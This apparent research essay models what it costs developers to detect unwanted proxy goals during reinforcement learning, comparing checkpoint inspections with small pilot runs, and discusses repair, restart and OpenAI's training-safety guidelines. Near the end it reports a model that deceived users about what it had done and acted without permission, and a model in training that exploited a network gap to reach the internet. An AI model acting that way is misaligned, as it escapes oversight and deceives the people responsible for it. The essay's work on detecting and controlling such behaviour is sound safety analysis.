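Let one main run use 1 unit of compute. The comparison counts only the compute developers use beyond that. Let q be the chance that the main run, left alone, would end with a proxy goal the developers can't accept. They train k pilots, each using a fraction s of the main run's compute. All the numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose first that both methods always detect the proxy, and that the developers can then prevent it by adding distinguishing levels at negligible cost. The expected costs are

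checkpoints: qf

pilots: ks.

With q = 0.3, k = 5 and s = 0.02, the pilots cost 0.1 regardless of their results. Checkpoints cost the same if f = 1/3, since 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. An inspection at 10% of training would cost 0.03, and one at 50% would cost 0.15.

The break-even fraction is ks/q, so the comparison favours pilots more when they need less compute or when proxies are more frequent. If all the pilots together used only 1% of the main run's compute, about the share used by Bhagia and colleagues' small models, they would take less compute than any inspection later than about 3% of training. But pilots may have to be larger to reveal goals than to predict benchmark scores.

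The model also assumes that the restarted run ends well. If the developers change only the seed, the new run has the same 30% chance of adopting a proxy, and they may have to restart several times. The expected loss is then qf/(1 − q), which is 0.143 at f = 1/3 instead of 0.1.

### When an inspection misses the proxy

Now suppose that a missed proxy comes to light only in the finished model, and that the developers have to train it again. Each miss costs a whole run. If checkpoints detect a proxy with probability d and pilots with probability e, the expected costs are

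checkpoints: q[df + (1 − d)]

pilots: ks + q(1 − e)

both: ks + q(1 − e)[df + (1 − d)].

The last formula assumes the two methods miss proxies independently. With f = 0.1, d = 0.6 and e = 0.8, checkpoints cost 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 and pilots cost 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.160. Using both costs 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.46, or about 0.128. With no inspection, the cost would be 0.3.

Using both is only slightly cheaper than using checkpoints alone. The pilots save 0.110 in restarts and cost 0.100 to train, so a small change in the inputs can make them cost more than they save, as happens when q falls below about 27%.

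Five pilots are too many for developers who also inspect a checkpoint. Suppose each pilot independently has a 27.5% chance of revealing the proxy, so that five pilots detect it 80% of the time. If developers use only pilots, the fifth saves slightly more than it costs, but a sixth would not. A checkpoint inspection catches many of the proxies that the first few pilots miss, so developers who use both methods need only two or three pilots. This reduces the total from 0.128 to about 0.11.

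Misses account for 0.12 of the checkpoint total of 0.138, and early restarts for only 0.018, so waiting for a more reliable reading can be worthwhile. If inspection at 30% of training caught 90% of proxies, the total would fall to 0.111, even though each restart would waste three times as much compute. Inspecting at both points would lower it further, to 0.3 × (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.1) = 0.075, if the second inspection caught everything the first would have caught plus another 30% of the proxies. Adding five pilots would raise that total to 0.115.

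A miss can cost more or less than one run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and improved the model's alignment, then restored limited access. If a repair of this kind cost half a run per miss, checkpoints would cost 0.078 runs, pilots 0.130 and both together 0.116. If each miss cost five runs, perhaps because customers were already using the model, the totals would be 0.618, 0.400 and 0.224. Once a miss costs more than about 1.4 runs, pilots alone are cheaper than checkpoints alone, because in this example they miss half as many proxies.

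### Shared misses and false alarms

The two methods' misses are probably correlated. Developers are likely to test checkpoints and pilots with the same list of candidate proxies, so both methods can miss a proxy that isn't on the list. In the worst case, the checkpoint inspection misses everything that the pilots missed. Using both then costs 0.160, the same as pilots alone and more than checkpoints alone.

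The cost between these extremes depends on how often checkpoints detect proxies that the pilots missed. If that rate is below about 41%, using checkpoints alone would cost less. But the rate could also be higher than the 60% average, because small pilots may miss a proxy that requires an ability they lack, while a checkpoint of the full-sized model may already have it. If checkpoints detected every proxy that the pilots missed, using both methods would cost 0.106.

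A false alarm from a pilot leads the developers to add some unnecessary levels to the training, while a false alarm from a checkpoint may lead them to throw away a good run. If inspection at f = 0.1 wrongly flags 40% of good runs, this adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028, bringing the total for checkpoints to 0.166, which is higher than the total for pilots. If the developers use both methods, there are more good runs to flag by mistake, because the pilots have already led them to prevent most of the proxies, and the total is 0.165.

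| Invented case, with f = 0.1 | Checkpoints | Five pilots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proxy detected | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Independent misses | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Checkpoints miss all that pilots miss | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Independent misses, 40% false alarms at checkpoints | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| Independent misses, q = 0.6 instead of 0.3 | 0.276 | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Independent misses, each costing five runs | 0.618 | 0.400 | 0.224 |

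Developers can reduce the cost of false alarms by checking each alarm before acting on it. At the 40% rate, inspection would flag 46% of all main runs, and only 39% of those alarms would be correct. Suppose developers train a short branch after each alarm, at a cost of 0.02, to see whether the proxy persists. If this exposes three quarters of the false alarms and dismisses no real ones, checkpoints cost 0.154 and both methods together cost 0.145, which are again lower than the 0.160 for pilots.

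Repeated inspections produce more false alarms. If each of the two inspections described earlier has a 20% false-alarm rate, the cost rises from 0.075 to 0.123, because a false alarm at 30% of training wastes three times as much as one at 10%. That is still less than the 0.152 for a single inspection at 10% with the same false-alarm rate.

### The cost of testing and waiting

The formulas assume that inspection takes no compute. Running an agent through a few thousand test levels usually takes little compute compared with training it, but each of Elliott and colleagues' estimates of the local learning coefficient took more than training the agent.

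Continuous monitoring can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). The system looks for actions such as unauthorized access and data theft, so it doesn't read a model's goal. But if a method for reading goals also added 20%, and inference made up half of a run's compute, applying the method throughout the run would use 0.1 of the run's compute, as much as the five pilots.

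Developers also care about time. Pilots can delay the main run, though perhaps not by much if they train on other chips while developers prepare it. A restart delays the release by at least the time already spent on the run. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted the kind of delay pilots can cause by keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed model behaviour and tested its safeguards in smaller-scale training. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

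Counting only compute leaves out the ground a company may lose to competitors during a delay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause in training hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The same losses could discourage developers from acting on a checkpoint late in a run. They might demand stronger evidence of a proxy goal at 80% of training than at 10%, although the finished model would do the same harm either way.

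### Can repair replace a restart?

The comparison so far assumes that developers restart training whenever they believe an alarm. They could instead attempt a repair, which keeps some of the training already done. Suppose the attempt costs r and works with probability p, and that the developers restart if it fails. Their expected cost is r + (1 − p)f, compared with f for restarting immediately, so the attempt is worthwhile if r is less than pf. If r = 0.03, the chance of success must be above 30% at 10% of training, but only above 5% at 60%.

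A repair may also seem to work when it hasn't. Suppose 70% of repairs succeed, 20% visibly fail, and 10% leave a proxy that the developers discover only in the finished model. At f = 0.1, trying the repair costs 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.15, while a restart costs 0.1. At f = 0.6, the repair costs 0.25 and a restart costs 0.6. With these hidden failures, a restart costs less until about 16% of training, even though most repairs work.

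The least disruptive repair is to add distinguishing levels and continue training. If the developers have misidentified the proxy, the new levels may not penalize it. Even if they have identified it correctly, early preferences can outlast a change of reward, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, and a behaviour that is no longer observed can return quickly, as hacking did for Beigi and colleagues. The developers therefore need to test the repaired agent in distinguishing levels that differ from the ones they added.

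They can instead return to an earlier checkpoint, at training fraction g, and continue from there. If they find the proxy at 50% of training and return to 20%, they lose 0.3 of a run instead of 0.5. But an early checkpoint may appear free of the proxy only because the agent wasn't yet competent enough to show it. The developers also have to improve the environments, because otherwise the same training may well produce the same proxy again.

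OpenAI seems to have chosen this kind of return for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it decided not to release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning runs. The base model is in effect a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, so restarting from it keeps all the earlier training on text. If that training took 70% of the total compute (an invented share), repeating the whole reinforcement learning stage would take 0.3 of a full run's compute. Restarting from the base model doesn't help if the proxy comes from the text, as Arghal and colleagues suspect for their model's attraction to useless keys.

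If the developers don't know which repair will work, they can train several branches of one checkpoint under different environments. One branch might add levels with the coin away from the wall, another might remove the wall, and a third might do both. Four branches of length 0.02 add up to 0.08, but if the developers continue the main run from the best branch, its 0.02 counts as progress and the extra training is only 0.06. Since the branches start from the same weights, differences between them are easier to attribute to the environments than differences between pilots with different seeds. But the order of the data still varies, and the best of several branches may be best only by luck.

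| Response to a proxy found at fraction f | Extra compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | f | The new run adopts another proxy |
| Change the environments and continue | Any added training | The old proxy persists or returns |
| Return to a checkpoint at fraction g | f − g | The tendency was already present at g |
| Train n branches of length b and keep one | (n − 1)b, plus any added training | The chosen branch did well by chance |

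### Can a network fully recover from its early training?

A repaired network might also end up less capable than one trained properly from the start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training images about as well as networks trained on the full dataset from the start, but did worse on new images. Ash and Adams closed much of the gap by shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second stage.

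The timing of poor data can matter too. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained networks on blurred images before switching to sharp ones. When the blur lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, even after much more training. Starting with upside-down images caused no lasting damage. Whether a late repair works can therefore depend on the kind of fault, so developers can't assume a single point in training after which all repairs fail.

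*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in agents. In an extreme test, an agent trained very heavily on its first 100 interactions with the environment could not learn the task afterwards, even with hundreds of thousands of new interactions. The paper's remedy is to reset part of the network from time to time while keeping the stored experience. This suggests that developers with a faulty checkpoint could compromise between repair and restart by reinitializing some layers and retraining them on better data. This approach suits algorithms that store and reuse experience, which many methods for training language models don't do.

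Later work shows the problem can build up over a long period. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on long series of tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Regularly reinitializing a few little-used units prevented this. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion training tokens. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the later checkpoint did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks. A later checkpoint can therefore be a worse starting point for a repair, besides putting more compute at risk.

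In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took classifiers that relied on shortcuts, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and retrained only the last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This worked about as well as far more complicated methods. The networks had already learnt features that detect the birds, so retraining only had to give those features more weight.

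Repair should thus be easier if the network already represents what the intended goal requires. Developers could probe a checkpoint for the coin's position before deciding whether to repair or restart. If the probe can read the position, the agent may need only brief training to start using it. Otherwise, the agent may have to learn to detect the coin as well as seek it, which makes a restart more attractive. However, these experiments measure accuracy, reward or the ability to learn rather than goals, so they don't show how often a repaired agent will still pursue its old proxy.

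### What OpenAI would require before a run continues

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, bear directly on the decision to continue, repair or restart. They say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

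Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers make such a case for developing a system, including training it, as well as for deploying it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

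Several of the measures concern the training signal. Developers would look for faulty environments, adjust the graders to penalize hacks, and track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. These measures address reward hacking more than goal misgeneralization, where developers who reviewed the graders would find nothing to correct.

Alignment evaluations, worst-case stress tests and analysis of earlier runs, all included in Thezvi's summary of the guidelines, could also reveal a proxy. Developers could use distinguishing environments in the evaluations and treat earlier runs as pilots. Those runs are already paid for, so s in the cost model would be close to zero, but a run with an older model or different environments may be a poor guide to the next one.

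The guidelines would also make it harder to overlook a bad reading. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of the team would write a dissenting report on flaws in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. If one of them asks for a restart, it costs the company the f of the model. Three independent vetoes should reduce misses but may produce more false alarms.

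After a serious incident, researchers would run ablation or resampling experiments to find out how the behaviour arose. In an ablation, they would remove one part of the training and check whether the behaviour still appears, which requires branches or pilots. The total should include the cost of these experiments, because without them the developers may restart with the fault still in place.

OpenAI also wants to be able to roll back a run and trace where a misaligned model's outputs have been used. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives data generation and grading as examples. The formula for checkpoints leaves out these uses. If a checkpoint at 30% of training has already graded answers for a second run, the developers may have to repeat part of that run too, which would make the loss greater than 0.3.

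Thezvi would welcome full implementation but doubts that all of this together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi also worries about arguments that rely on listing risks one by one. Tests for listed proxies share this weakness.

OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company has also agreed to give outside assessors access to training checkpoints. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is separate from testing how the checkpoints behave, and it could help identify a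 tendency that later training would strengthen.

### Harm during training

The cost model counts a run stopped at 10% as a loss of 0.1 and leaves out any damage that an agent with access to tools does before then. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own compute will underestimate the value of finding a harmful goal early.

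Counting repairs tends to favour pilots. A small model is usually less able to break out of its test environment, and if it reveals the proxy goal, the developers can change the training before a more capable model learns the same goal. With checkpoints, the main model has already been acting for some time before the first inspection. The difference is smaller if the pilots are nearly as capable as the main model, or if both train without access to anything they could damage.

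OpenAI says it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. It doesn't rely on knowing a model's goal at this stage. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures limit the harm an agent can do before the first inspection, but somebody still has to notice the problem and order the halt.
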